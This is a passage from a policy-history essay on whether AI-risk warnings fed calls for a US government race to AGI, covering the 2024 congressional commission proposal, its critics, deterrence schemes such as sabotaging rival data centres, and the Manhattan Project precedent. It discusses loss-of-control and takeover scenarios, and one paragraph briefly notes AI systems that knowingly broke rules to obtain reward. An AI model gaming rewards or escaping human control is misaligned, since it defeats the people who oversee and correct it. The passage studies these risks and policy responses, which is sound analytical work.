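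Kuiken probably made the proposal between 1 February and 11 October 2024. The record of the Commission's technology hearing on the first date does not name him among the commissioners, and the annual report includes information up to the second. That places the proposal after the Senate forums and at about the time that Aschenbrenner's essay was circulating. The timing is consistent with the warnings or the essay having influenced him, but in 2024 anyone interested in technology policy was hearing about AGI from many sources.

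Kuiken told Axios he supported the program mainly because AGI seemed to be "the direction that everyone is headed" and he thought it critical for the United States to get there first. He had also told his colleagues that "we should assume that at any time we are going to be surprised" by China's progress. He argued that they should not count on the intelligence agencies to warn them in time, so the country had to act decisively without waiting for proof.

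His first reason suggests the AI companies had some influence. By 2024 OpenAI and several competitors described AGI as their goal, and an official could learn from their websites that "everyone" was headed there. Many of the companies' founders had taken the idea from the AI-risk community, so the community's warnings may still have reached Kuiken indirectly, through people who were trying to build AGI.

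Kuiken's second reason assumes that China is trying to build AGI. This assumption is difficult to test, because if American intelligence finds no Chinese AGI program, the program may be hidden. On this reasoning, the United States should hurry whether or not it finds one. Aschenbrenner had likewise told readers to assume a full Chinese effort. The two men may have reasoned alike because one had read the other, but people who work on defence routinely plan for the worst case, and Kuiken had worked on defence in the Senate for years.

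He told the story in answer to a question about DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had startled Washington with a cheap and capable model in January 2025. That may have made the argument about surprise more prominent in his memory than it had been in the original discussion.

### The answer about loss of control

Axios also asked Kuiken and Randall Schriver, then the Commission's vice chair, how they had accounted for the concern that humans could lose control of AGI. Kuiken answered, "I would rather have the United States government with this capability," and added that he would choose American democracy over the Chinese government "any day of the week". He said there were "definitely risks along the way" and that people would have to confront them.

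Kuiken mostly addressed which government should have AGI rather than whether any government could control it. If AGI escapes its builders' control, an American program does not give the American government the capability he wanted it to have. Like Aschenbrenner, he treated the danger as a problem to solve during the race rather than a reason to avoid one, but he did not include Aschenbrenner's plan to use a lead for safety work.

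When Axios asked about regulation, Schriver said the administration was not "completely allergic" to it. He said he would worry more if Americans were complacent while China surged ahead.

Kuiken is the closest example on the public record of an official who heard the warnings firsthand and then proposed a race. He is therefore important to the claim that the warnings fed interest in racing, but his testimony only partly supports it. Nobody asked him what first convinced him that AGI mattered, and he did not credit Bengio, Bourgon or anyone else who had warned the senators. The same forums had also brought in Schmidt, Karp and Alexandr Wang, who wanted the armed forces to adopt AI faster. Kuiken may have learned from the warnings that AGI was real, but the reasons he gave for acquiring it were about competition with China.

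### Helberg and the February hearing

Jacob Helberg, an adviser to Karp at Palantir, defended the recommendation more forcefully in public than any other commissioner. He told Reuters on the day of publication that "China is racing towards AGI" and that "it's critical that we take them extremely seriously." He also said that a shortage of energy infrastructure was holding back the training of large models, and suggested that faster permits for data centres might help.

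Helberg already held most of the relevant beliefs before Aschenbrenner published. In February 2024 he and Michael Wessel co-chaired the hearing published as *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024). In his opening statement he described AI as "a factory for intelligence", a system that could solve any puzzle, find a way into an enemy's computers or locate tanks in a satellite image. This comes close to describing AGI, though he did not use the term there.

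He also explained why he wanted more than a narrow lead. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so if it matched American technology and productivity, he reasoned, it could have four times the economy and perhaps four times the military. He concluded that "parity means the West is losing" and that the goal should be "technology dominance". The case for racing requires that coming second be intolerable, and he argued for that from population and economic growth, without assuming an intelligence explosion or relying on anyone's warnings about one.

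The hearing's three panels covered Chinese technology products in the United States, China's military use of AI and quantum technology, and commercial progress in several fields. No panel was about AGI. The hearing still had an indirect connection to the AI-risk world, because several witnesses came from research centres that Open Philanthropy had funded, including CSET, RAND and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Jacob Stokes of CNAS based some of his testimony, *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* (2024), on technical advice from colleagues in the center's AI Safety and Stability Project.

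*What U.S.–China Cooperation on AI Could Look Like* (Heath and Morrone, 2024) reports that Stokes urged the United States to engage with China "in a clear-eyed way on military AI risk". He did not call for a race. His was the only advice connected to AI safety that visibly entered the Commission's work. The commissioners chose to compete instead, and none of the recommendations in the technology chapter takes up his suggestion.

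### Where the words could have come from

The recommendation has no endnote, so its origin has to be inferred from its wording. The phrase "Manhattan Project" is weak evidence, because Americans have compared large government programs to the Manhattan Project for decades. In 2017, Altman warned officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project." Levin and Maas used the comparison in 2020, and Aschenbrenner made it familiar to a wider audience in June 2024.

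The phrase "Manhattan Project" was also in use on the political right. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that allies of Donald Trump had drafted an executive order to launch a series of "Manhattan Projects" for military technology and to review AI regulation they considered burdensome. The reported projects were for defence in general, not for AGI, but the draft shows that people in Washington with no interest in extinction risk were using the phrase while the commissioners were preparing their report. Helberg supported Trump's campaign and later joined his State Department, so he could easily have known of such thinking, but there is no evidence that he brought the phrase to the Commission.

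The definition of AGI is slightly more revealing. Its description of a system that would surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task" closely resembles Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, which Aschenbrenner had quoted. By 2024, however, versions of Good's definition had spread to textbooks, company websites and newspaper explainers. The recommendation uses none of the AI-risk community's rarer terms, such as "decisive strategic advantage", "intelligence explosion" or "alignment". Its drafter may have read Aschenbrenner closely and left these terms out, but could also have written the passage after reading a few news articles.

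Congress had also heard about China's pursuit of AGI before the essay was published. In September 2023, William Hannas, the lead analyst at CSET, told a House subcommittee about China's progress toward what he called "general artificial intelligence (AGI)" (*Managing the dual challenges of Chinese technology appropriation*, Hannas 2023). He had studied China's acquisition of foreign technology for decades, and said the subject fascinated and terrified him. He and his colleagues had published a study of China's paths to general AI in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT was released.

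CSET's funding gave this work some connection to the AI-risk world. But Hannas was alarmed by what China might do, and his testimony shows that an expert could present AGI to Congress as a problem of competition with China. Advocates of the premise about China did not need to borrow it from people worried about extinction.

AI and data centre companies also stood to gain from the recommendation, which would have brought them long contracts and scarce equipment. Reuters noted that OpenAI had asked for more government funding a week earlier. That proposal came too late to have shaped the report, which used information only up to October, but companies had been making similar requests all year. Helberg worked for a company that sold AI software to the Pentagon. There is no record of a company asking the Commission for an AGI program.

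### The critics and the missile gap

Lovely mainly objected that Helberg had no evidence for his statement about China. China's often-quoted 2017 plan set a target of a trillion-yuan AI industry by 2030. Lovely compared this target with commercial forecasts for 2030 and concluded that it suggested ordinary industrial growth, well short of a machine that would transform the economy. He did not claim to know that China was not racing, but he argued that the commissioners would have put good evidence in the report if they had it. Helberg did not reply to Lovely's request for comment.

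He also found mistakes that made him doubt the drafters' understanding of the technology. They referred to a "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and called OpenAI a closed model when it is a company. These errors have little bearing on China's intentions, but they make it less likely that anyone who knew AI well, including the researchers who write about its risks, had checked the text.

Lovely compared the recommendation to the "missile gap". After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American officials and politicians warned that the Soviets would soon have far more long-range nuclear missiles than the United States. Some Air Force projections put the Soviet total in the hundreds. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in the 1960 presidential election. In 1961, satellite photographs showed no such gap. By Lovely's account, the Soviets had four of these missiles and the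 Americans had dozens. The United States still later deployed 1,000 missiles of a new type.

The missile gap comparison fits Helberg's statement better than it fits the report. The missile gap was a claim that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead, while the commissioners wrote that America led in AI models. A mistaken belief in a Chinese AGI program might also last much longer than belief in the missile gap did. Satellites could eventually count missile launchers, but no photograph can show whether a data centre is training an ordinary chatbot or something meant to become AGI.

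Kuiken could have answered with the example of the first Soviet atomic test. In July 1949 the CIA thought the test would most probably come in mid-1953, but it came the following month. Rivals do sometimes surprise American intelligence, and officials who had waited for firm evidence in 1949 would have waited too long. But always assuming that a rival is ahead of expectations protects only against underestimating it. If the rival is not racing, the assumption leads to another false alarm like the missile gap, and the American program it justifies may persuade the rival to start.

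Dean Ball, a technology policy analyst who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, thought the AGI passage read as if it had been inserted into the report. The Commission's activities that year give this some support. None of its six hearings was about AGI. The briefing topics named in the report's covering letter include Hong Kong, Taiwan and Chinese surveillance from the air, but not advanced AI. The letter lists visits to Taiwan, Japan and three American military commands, but none to an AI laboratory. Since Kuiken brought the idea to his colleagues himself, they may have added it to a chapter that the staff had built from other material.

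However, all 12 commissioners, from both parties, voted to approve the report. They also agreed that the AGI program belonged among their ten most important recommendations, so they did not overlook it. The vote shows that by late 2024 a politically mixed group of China specialists did not think it absurd to ask Congress for AGI, which would have been very surprising in 2021. It does not show how carefully they had considered the idea, since a member who cared mostly about trade could have accepted a colleague's AI proposal and expected the same in return.

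People who had spent years warning about AGI, including the physicist Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, were among the proposal's first opponents. If their warnings had helped to produce it, they had not wanted that result.

### What Congress did

Congress did not act quickly. When Axios spoke to the two commissioners in February 2025, they were still circulating the report among lawmakers and officials, and Congress was busy with the budget. Axios expected work on specific legislation to pick up.

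The proposal has not led to the program the Commission wanted. The annual defence act Congress passed in December 2025 instead required the Defense Department to set up a committee to forecast progress toward AGI and plan for it. This is closer to the senators' roadmap than to the Commission's call for a race.

The recommendation is good evidence that the idea of racing to AGI had reached an official body whose members were willing to endorse it. Because the response was weak, the recommendation is much poorer evidence of what the legislators who control funding believed. They may have rejected the argument, thought the companies were moving fast enough without help, or never read the recommendation.

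### The quantum comparison

The Commission's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) made 28 recommendations and again named ten as the most important. Nine of the ten are public, and none of those calls for an AGI program. The remaining one is in a classified annex and concerns competition with China in advanced technology, so it may or may not deal with AGI.

The commissioners had turned to a different race, asking Congress to adopt a national goal of "Quantum First" by 2030. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) led with the proposal. Quantum computers use the physics of very small particles to do certain calculations that are impractical for ordinary machines. A powerful enough one could break the codes that protect most private communication.

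The Commission's case for building a code-breaking machine closely resembles the case for racing to AGI. It wrote that being first could have "irreversible strategic consequences", and presumed that China was "actively racing" to build such a machine and was probably hiding its most advanced work. The Commission wanted the United States to build one before any adversary could use the technology against it.

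The Commission's later case for quantum computing also cited an irreversible advantage, a hidden Chinese program and a deadline, although no movement had spent twenty years warning that quantum computers would escape human control and kill everyone. This is among the best evidence that the Commission could have made the case for an AGI race without catastrophic-risk warnings, because it comes from the same institution only a year later, with eight of the same 12 members.

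One objection is that the commissioners made the AGI proposal first and may have learned from it how to argue for the quantum one. In 2024 they had made milder recommendations on quantum technology, asking for federal investment and a supply chain plan. If the warnings had shaped the AGI proposal, they could have indirectly influenced the quantum one too. A simpler explanation is that the commissioners had studied quantum technology more closely in the meantime, since they had visited companies and universities working on it in southern California.

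Another of the commissioners' 2025 recommendations fits poorly with a belief that China was racing to AGI. They proposed that companies stop selling certain advanced AI chips abroad and instead rent out access to them through the cloud, including to customers in China. Renting would let the United States identify users and cut them off, and the commissioners wanted checks against military use. Still, people who expected the first country with AGI to gain an unbeatable lead would have good reason to be wary of renting computing power to China.

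### The Commission's view in 2026

In March 2026 the Commission published *Two Loops*, a staff paper by Ngor Luong (2026) that undercut Helberg's statement about China. Luong had testified at the February 2024 hearing as a CSET analyst and later joined the Commission's staff. *Two Loops* repeats the 2024 definition of AGI and contrasts it with China's term, which Luong translates as "general AI". In her account, the Chinese term covers broadly capable systems and emphasises goals such as higher factory output, while AGI is about rivalling the human mind.

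Luong described American laboratories as betting on ever larger models, while China spread cheap, openly available ones through its factories and public services. She cited estimates that four American companies spent at least $350 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 and that China's main cloud providers spent less than $40 billion, though another estimate put the Chinese figure at $98 billion. On this view, China was seeking leadership through "ubiquitous adoption and iteration" rather than "a single breakthrough model".

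She left open whether China preferred this strategy or had adopted it only because American export controls kept it short of chips. The case for racing depends heavily on the answer. If China prefers wide adoption, the Commission asked the United States to race against a country that was pursuing something else, but if China only lacks chips, it might start racing to AGI once it has enough of them.

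Kuiken's emphasis had changed too. In August 2026 he told Reuters that the Commission's most important recommendation was for Congress to adopt a national data strategy, according to the Shanghai news site 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026). He argued that China had spent five years learning to collect and refine data and supply it quickly to the organisations that needed it. The Commission's accompanying study argued that American companies had used nearly all the training material on the open internet, while China was gathering data from factories and vehicles that could not be copied from websites.

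Schriver was the Commission's chair and Kuiken his deputy by the time it published its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) on 18 November. One chapter covers China's attempt to control every layer of AI technology, from chips to finished models, and another covers data. The summary in Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) lists no AGI program among the main proposals. The commissioners instead wanted security reviews of Chinese open models in sensitive American uses. They also wanted companies that export advanced AI chips to China to show that the sales would not use up manufacturing capacity the United States needed.

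## Warnings used as arguments against a government race to AGI

The day after the Commission published its 2024 proposal, Tegmark (2024) called an AGI race "a suicide race" in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*. Tegmark heads the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, and he believed at least as firmly as the commissioners that AGI would be powerful. His opposition shows that this belief alone was not enough to make people want their own government to build AGI first. Over the next two years, several other writers accepted that AGI would be decisive, or granted it for the sake of argument, and still opposed a race. They disagreed with supporters of a race mainly about control and about China.

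Tegmark defined AGI much as the Commission did. Like Good, he expected AGI to improve itself very quickly, and he thought nobody knew how to control it. Competitors in a race would have no time to learn how, and they would have every incentive to let it make decisions for them. He concluded that the country that built AGI first would not get the power it was racing for. He called the contest with China a "hopium war", fuelled by a delusional hope of controlling AGI.

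He still wanted the United States to lead. He proposed that it build "Tool AI", meaning useful systems that people can keep under control, for industry, science, medicine and defence. He said this would reinforce American leadership for generations.

Tegmark overstated parts of his case. He accused the report of "scientific fraud" for suggesting that AGI was almost certainly controllable, although the recommendation does not discuss control. He also wrote that the leading experts agree nobody could control AGI, when they are divided about how hard it would be. The bigger gap in his argument is that he did not propose a way to get China to decide against building AGI too. If no builder could control it, an American decision not to build it protects nobody unless China decides the same.

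### The Manhattan Trap

A month later, *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) addressed the problem of China. Futerman was the critic who had accused Aschenbrenner of making a race more likely. The paper granted, as supporters of racing must believe, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. It argued that anyone who believes both should not want to race.

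If superintelligence could make their nuclear deterrents useless, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence and might attack before the Americans finished it. Katzke and Futerman saw only three ways to avoid this danger. Rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then they would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either. The United States might hide the project, but enormous data centres are hard to conceal. Or its rivals might hold off because they expected to win, which implies a race so close that nobody can spare time for safety. Better security does not solve the problem, because stopping China from stealing the results would protect the American lead but give China more reason to attack.

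Katzke and Futerman pointed out that a superintelligent system able to defeat every army on earth would be a mortal danger to its builders if they lost control of it, though they took no position on how likely that was. Such a system would also have to improve very suddenly, or rivals would keep up, and that would leave little time to learn how to control it. Even if control worked, the few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as over foreigners. American democracy, which supporters of a race say they want to protect, might not survive that.

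Katzke and Futerman thought a "trust dilemma" was a better model of a race to AGI than the prisoner's dilemma, which people who think a race is inevitable often have in mind. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration of a trust dilemma, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country that expects its rival to hold back therefore prefers to hold back too, and races only because it fears that the rival will. With these numbers, holding back is the better bet whenever the chance that the rival will do the same is above one in nine, and even imperfect inspections could give a government that much confidence.

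The conclusion depends on assigning a low payoff to racing alone. A government that expects to win and keep control would value a solo victory at more than 10 points, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma again for that government. Katzke and Futerman would answer that nobody who believes in decisive advantage can expect to win so safely, because the same belief makes both war and loss of control more likely.

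One of their own examples shows how little separates building a superintelligence from holding back. Suppose American leaders think there is a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence they build themselves, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they do not. Suppose they also consider Chinese domination as bad as extinction. If they care only about national survival, they will build it, although they accept that it might kill everyone. If inspections in China then lowered the 20% to 5%, the same leaders would hold back, even though their estimate of the danger from AI had not changed.

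### Mutual sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rejected the Commission's plan on national security grounds. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which had published the 2023 extinction statement. Schmidt had chaired the NSCAI, and Wang had urged Congress to move faster on military AI. The three wrote that if people let AI systems automate AI research at full speed, losing control was "highly likely and the default". They also thought that a country that alone had superintelligence might overwhelm the others as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs.

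"Superintelligence Strategy" imagined the American project as a desert compound that satellites could easily find. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had not proposed a compound, but any large project would be similarly easy to detect. The paper argued that China would not stand by while the United States built an AI that it might use to dominate China or might lose control of.

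They called the alternative "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. It begins when a government starts a project to get superintelligence before anyone else. Its rivals find out, because large data centres are visible and AI companies are easy to spy on. They see that if the project succeeds, they will be at its owner's mercy, and if the AI escapes control, they may die with everyone else. So they interfere with the project, secretly at first, then openly with cyberattacks, and as a last resort by striking the data centres. Moving the data centres underground would not help much, because construction could take three to five times as long and spies and hackers could still get in. A government considering such a project can foresee all this, so it does not start.

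Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed ways for governments to make this standoff safer. Each government would tell the others in advance how it would respond to a threatening project, put its data centres far from cities, and accept inspections, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs commercial chatbots. They compared these measures to the 1972 treaty in which the superpowers limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

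This is good evidence that people at home in national security circles could accept the extinction warning and publicly oppose a sprint. Schmidt's own position was less clear, since two months earlier his organisation, SCSP, had called for programs like the Manhattan Project. The three men opposed an attempt to gain a monopoly, but they still wanted the United States to compete, to make more of its own AI chips and drones, and to adopt AI weapons. They dismissed a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the same dangerous abilities that would trigger it.

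Their critics doubt that governments would carry out the threat. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, although they think an obvious intelligence explosion might change that. One of the precedents in *Superintelligence Strategy* supports this doubt. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program. It did not attack, even though China had no bomb to retaliate with, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

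*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) raises other problems. Sabotaging data centres does not stop the spread of better algorithms and chips, which may eventually make giant data centres unnecessary. If companies learn to defend themselves against hackers and spies, missiles will be the only threat left. And deterrence fails if even one government does not believe in it. Hendrycks and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They did not expect the standoff to last for decades, and hoped that governments would use the time to agree on inspections. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that a delay could be valuable, but cannot say whether it would be worth the added risk of war.

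### What it would take to make holding back worthwhile

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstructed the case for racing from essentially the four familiar premises. They put it in a payoff table and changed the entries as their argument went on. The numbers below are one country's payoffs from each outcome.

| Outcome | Case for racing | With the added risks | With doubts about decisive advantage | With cooperation |
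|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The warnings made a race look less worthwhile for both sides because they described several independent ways AI could cause a catastrophe. People might lose control of it, a small group might use an obedient AGI to seize power, a frightened rival might start a war, or competition might lead people to hand over more and more decisions until they no longer ran anything. Research on making AI obedient addresses only the first danger, and racing weakens that research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models, and a test that reveals a danger is of little use to a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop.

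One argument is that racing alone is less valuable because being first may not be enough. If AI progress came in numbered levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29, and theft, copying and sabotage all make a large lead hard to keep.

The two philosophers caution that only the order of the numbers in their table matters. The table shows that the arguments about danger and decisive advantage do not by themselves defeat the case for racing. Before the benefits of cooperation are counted, a country that races does at least as well as one that holds back, whatever its rival does. Counting those benefits raises the value of mutual restraint to 5, so a country should hold back if it expects its rival to do so. If it is certain that the rival will race, it still does better by racing.

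Supporters of racing can object that China will race whatever the United States does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that no country is certain to race, and that American restraint would make a Chinese race less likely. In 2025 they saw little government money going into the most advanced systems, researchers still moving between countries, and many companies publishing their models, none of which they would expect in a real race. They do not say what a country should do if it is certain its rival will race anyway.

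In a footnote they mention, but do not pursue, the possibility that a race by both sides is worse than domination by the rival, because it may kill everyone. That could settle the question, since a country should then hold back even when its rival does not. The physicist Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime atomic program, took this view when his colleagues wondered whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Katzke and Futerman quote him as preferring slavery under the Nazis to any chance of ending mankind. According to Hendrycks and his co-authors, he set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million, while they feared that officials in an AI race would accept a risk above 10%. They date the conversation after Germany's defeat, but Compton's own memoir puts it in 1942, which means he was prepared to lose the race while he still believed that Germany might get the bomb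 first.

In October 2026, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, now writing with the political scientist Matthew Rendall, argued that an American race has three dangers: the United States might lose, it might provoke a war, or everyone might lose control of AI. By then they could cite real AI systems that had knowingly broken rules to get a reward. On war, they worried that a country falling behind might let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for this. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so both sides in a crisis might think they would win.

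They also answered Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead would buy time for safety. They saw little sign that the Trump administration cared whether superintelligence was properly aligned, and they warned that an American monopoly could produce an American dictator.

Rendall and colleagues recommend that the United States research ways to control AI and share them even without a treaty, just as it told the Soviet Union during the Cold War about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A hawk could object that an AI system that follows orders is also a better weapon, so sharing these methods might strengthen China. They answer that no country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. This is true, but a rival could still use the same methods to build obedient weapons.

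They argue that persuading leaders to take superintelligence seriously could make war more likely, which supports critics of the warnings. Leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction may underestimate the danger of losing control, but they are also unlikely to start a war to stop a rival from building it.

These arguments against racing come from a fairly small group. Dung and Anthony Aguirre, of Tegmark's institute, also co-wrote *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. Apart from Schmidt and Wang, most of these people are researchers or campaigners who have never been responsible for a country's defence. They show that a person can consistently believe in AGI's power and oppose a race, but not how many officials would do so.

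### A plan for a national project

In April 2025, Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI gave much the same warning in *America's Superintelligence Project*, but they also examined how the government could build superintelligence despite the danger. They had spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including AI researchers, intelligence professionals and constitutional lawyers. They wrote that superintelligence might be impossible to control, that this should be "a huge factor" in national strategy, and that private laboratories were cutting corners on the problem.

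The Harrises wanted a new, heavily protected data centre and a chain of command like the one for nuclear weapons, so that no person or small group could use the system unchecked. The project would have to test its methods of control before deciding which abilities to develop. It would also work to disrupt similar projects abroad, and eventually pass the economic benefits on to ordinary Americans. Many of their recommendations were for better security, whether or not the government launched a project, because they thought American laboratories were so exposed to spying that the country had no real lead.

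They differed from Tegmark mainly over China. "The race to superintelligence is already on," they wrote, so caution had to be balanced against "an imperative for speed". Their evidence included Chinese plans to spend about $250 billion, adjusted for local prices, on infrastructure, which they said "could be viewed as" a first step toward a national superintelligence strategy. That wording is tentative, since a country would also need new data centres for ordinary commercial AI. If they were wrong about the race, they would lose much of their reason for haste but still have their doubts about control.

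Katzke and Futerman had already pointed out that the better the United States protects such a project from theft, the more reason China has to attack it. The Harrises recognised that progress toward superintelligence could cause a crisis or even a war. They hoped that early versions of the technology would help the United States hold off rivals and gain time, but this would work only if those versions arrived before an attack and could be controlled.

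They also said that their technical background and some conversations with friends at OpenAI convinced them in 2020 to work on AI and national security. That was three years before the public extinction warnings, which suggests that people inside the companies could bring others to this view without a public campaign. For the 2025 report, they spoke to dozens of congressional offices but did not say whether they had changed anyone's mind.

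### How a country would gain power from AGI

Most of these writers granted, at least for the sake of argument, that AGI or superintelligence would be decisive. Jacob Stokes, who had urged the Commission in 2024 to talk to China about military AI, questioned that assumption in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). He imagined a world where AGI had arrived or was about to, and concluded that having it "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance".

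He thought a country would have to use AGI for particular valuable tasks, and that AGI would have to do them more cheaply than the alternatives. Sometimes this would not work. An AGI might design an excellent missile interceptor in a week, for example, but people would still have to find the materials, build a factory and test thousands of interceptors while a rival worked on a way around them.

Stokes described five ways in which AGI could change the balance of power. It could speed up economic growth, give a country more influence over what people around the world read and see, or produce new military capabilities. People could lose control of it on a large scale. It could also have political consequences, and Stokes recommended programs to cushion AGI's effects on society and keep countries united. A country could therefore build AGI first and end up weaker, if the technology escaped its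 control or put so many people out of work that the country's politics broke down.

Stokes called his method "informed speculation", and nobody can yet test its conclusions. If superintelligence arrived within months of AGI and could design its own factories, it might soon overcome many of the obstacles he described. RAND has similarly asked whether an early lead in AGI would bring lasting economic dominance or only temporary gains.

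Despite his doubts about dominance, he still wanted the United States to compete with China. He recommended that it keep its technology from helping Chinese AI, and that it run an exercise on when and how it might stop China from developing AGI. He also wanted it to prepare to copy or steal AGI if China got there first. This last recommendation makes sense only if the country that comes second can still recover. Someone who holds that view has good reason to compete with China but much less reason to accept a serious risk of catastrophe to win.

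### The original Manhattan Project

American officials kept using the Commission's comparison to the Manhattan Project. In February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", according to Gibbons's *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026). His department later posted that AI was "the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN", quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*. People who want to restrain AI also use nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons from that history on subjects including international agreements, domestic safety rules and military strategy.

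Gibbons thinks such analogies are misdirecting American AI policy, although she finds one part of the comparison useful. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can likewise decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. But a released model does harm through other people's misuse rather than directly, as a nuclear weapon does. Nuclear weapons have also never been sold to the public to use and improve. She wants the government to have more time to deal with these threats, which a crash program would not give it.

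Some people who want the United States to win the race also object to the Manhattan Project analogy. An article in The National Interest (2025) argues that the atomic bomb came from decades of government-funded basic science and open exchange with allies, especially Britain, not from three years' work. On this view, a government that wants powerful AI should fund research and keep science open rather than imitate the project's secrecy and speed.

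A warning helped to start the original Manhattan Project. Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933 and tried to keep it secret because he feared what governments would do with it. After German chemists split the uranium atom in December 1938, he feared that Germany would build a bomb. In a letter to President Roosevelt that Einstein signed on 2 August 1939, he and Szilárd warned that extremely powerful bombs might be possible. They also warned about Germany as a rival, reporting that it had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over.

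Roosevelt responded to the letter by setting up a committee, which received $6,000 for its first experiments. A crash program began only after a British committee calculated in 1941 that a bomb would need about 11 kilograms of uranium-235 and could be ready during the war. For two years American officials had known that the weapon might be enormously powerful and that Germany might be building it, but they spent little until scientists told them it could be built soon. The NSCAI was in a similar position in 2021, when it thought AGI was decades away.

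Germany was not close to building an atomic bomb. In June 1942 the physicist Werner Heisenberg briefed Albert Speer, the armaments minister, who concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. German scientists continued a small reactor research program. The US Army took charge of the American project that summer without knowing this. An opinion piece in Common Dreams uses the episode to argue against a second Manhattan Project, but the fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1942, since Germany had excellent physicists and its scientists had discovered fission.

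The Americans learned in November 1944 that Germany had given up on building a bomb, when an Allied intelligence team found German scientists' papers in Strasbourg. They continued their own project. By then they had built enormous factories, and they were still at war with Japan. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Los Alamos laboratory that December after learning that the Germans had given up, and he was the only scientist to leave the project for reasons of conscience. Forty years later he recalled hearing the project's director, General Leslie Groves, say in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union. If his memory was accurate, Groves already saw the Soviet Union as a rival months before the Strasbourg discovery.

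The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) points out that the arms race that followed brought the country closer to destruction than it had ever been. Einstein told *Newsweek* in 1947 that if he had known the Germans would fail to build an atomic bomb, he would have done nothing to help start the American project.

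## White House strategy from the October 2024 memorandum to 2026

President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI on 24 October 2024, less than a month before the Commission publicly asked Congress for an AGI program. Unlike the Commission, Biden could direct federal agencies himself. He gave them dozens of instructions for developing, testing, buying and protecting AI, but did not tell any of them to build AGI.

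The *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), as archived in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, does not use the terms "AGI" or "superintelligence." It uses the term "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose systems near the cutting edge, which the drafters thought might become more powerful and general. A classified annex deals mainly with threats from adversaries, so officials may have thought more about AGI than the public text shows.

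The October 2024 memorandum instructed the AI Safety Institute, a new testing body in the Commerce Department, to examine at least two frontier models within 180 days if companies cooperated. The testers had to find out whether a model could help with cyberattacks, help make biological and chemical weapons, carry out malicious acts by itself, or automate the development of other models that could. The concern about AI acting by itself overlaps with the extinction warnings, though the memorandum never mentioned extinction.

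The October 2024 memorandum gave two main reasons for the United States to lead in AI. The first was that if the government was slow to use AI, it risked "losing ground to strategic competitors", who might soon spend more on research than American companies could match. The second was that American leadership would help like-minded countries work together to limit accidents and misuse. Aschenbrenner had also argued that an American lead would be good for safety, but he expected the leader to be able to overpower everyone else, which the memorandum did not claim.

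Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, presented the memorandum to officers at the National Defense University. In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, Sullivan (2024) said experts had given him very different forecasts. Some expected AI to keep improving exponentially, with each advance leading to others, and thought this could happen "well within this decade". Others expected progress to level off and thought the main task would be to apply existing AI. Sullivan wanted a policy that would work in either case.

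The faster forecast resembles Good's intelligence explosion, so some form of the idea had reached the president's national security adviser. Sullivan treated it as one possibility among several. Most of his speech was about getting the armed forces and intelligence agencies to use AI before their rivals did. He warned that the United States could have the best team and still "lose because we didn't put it on the field". That concern does not depend on AGI, and the NSCAI had raised much the same worry in 2021.

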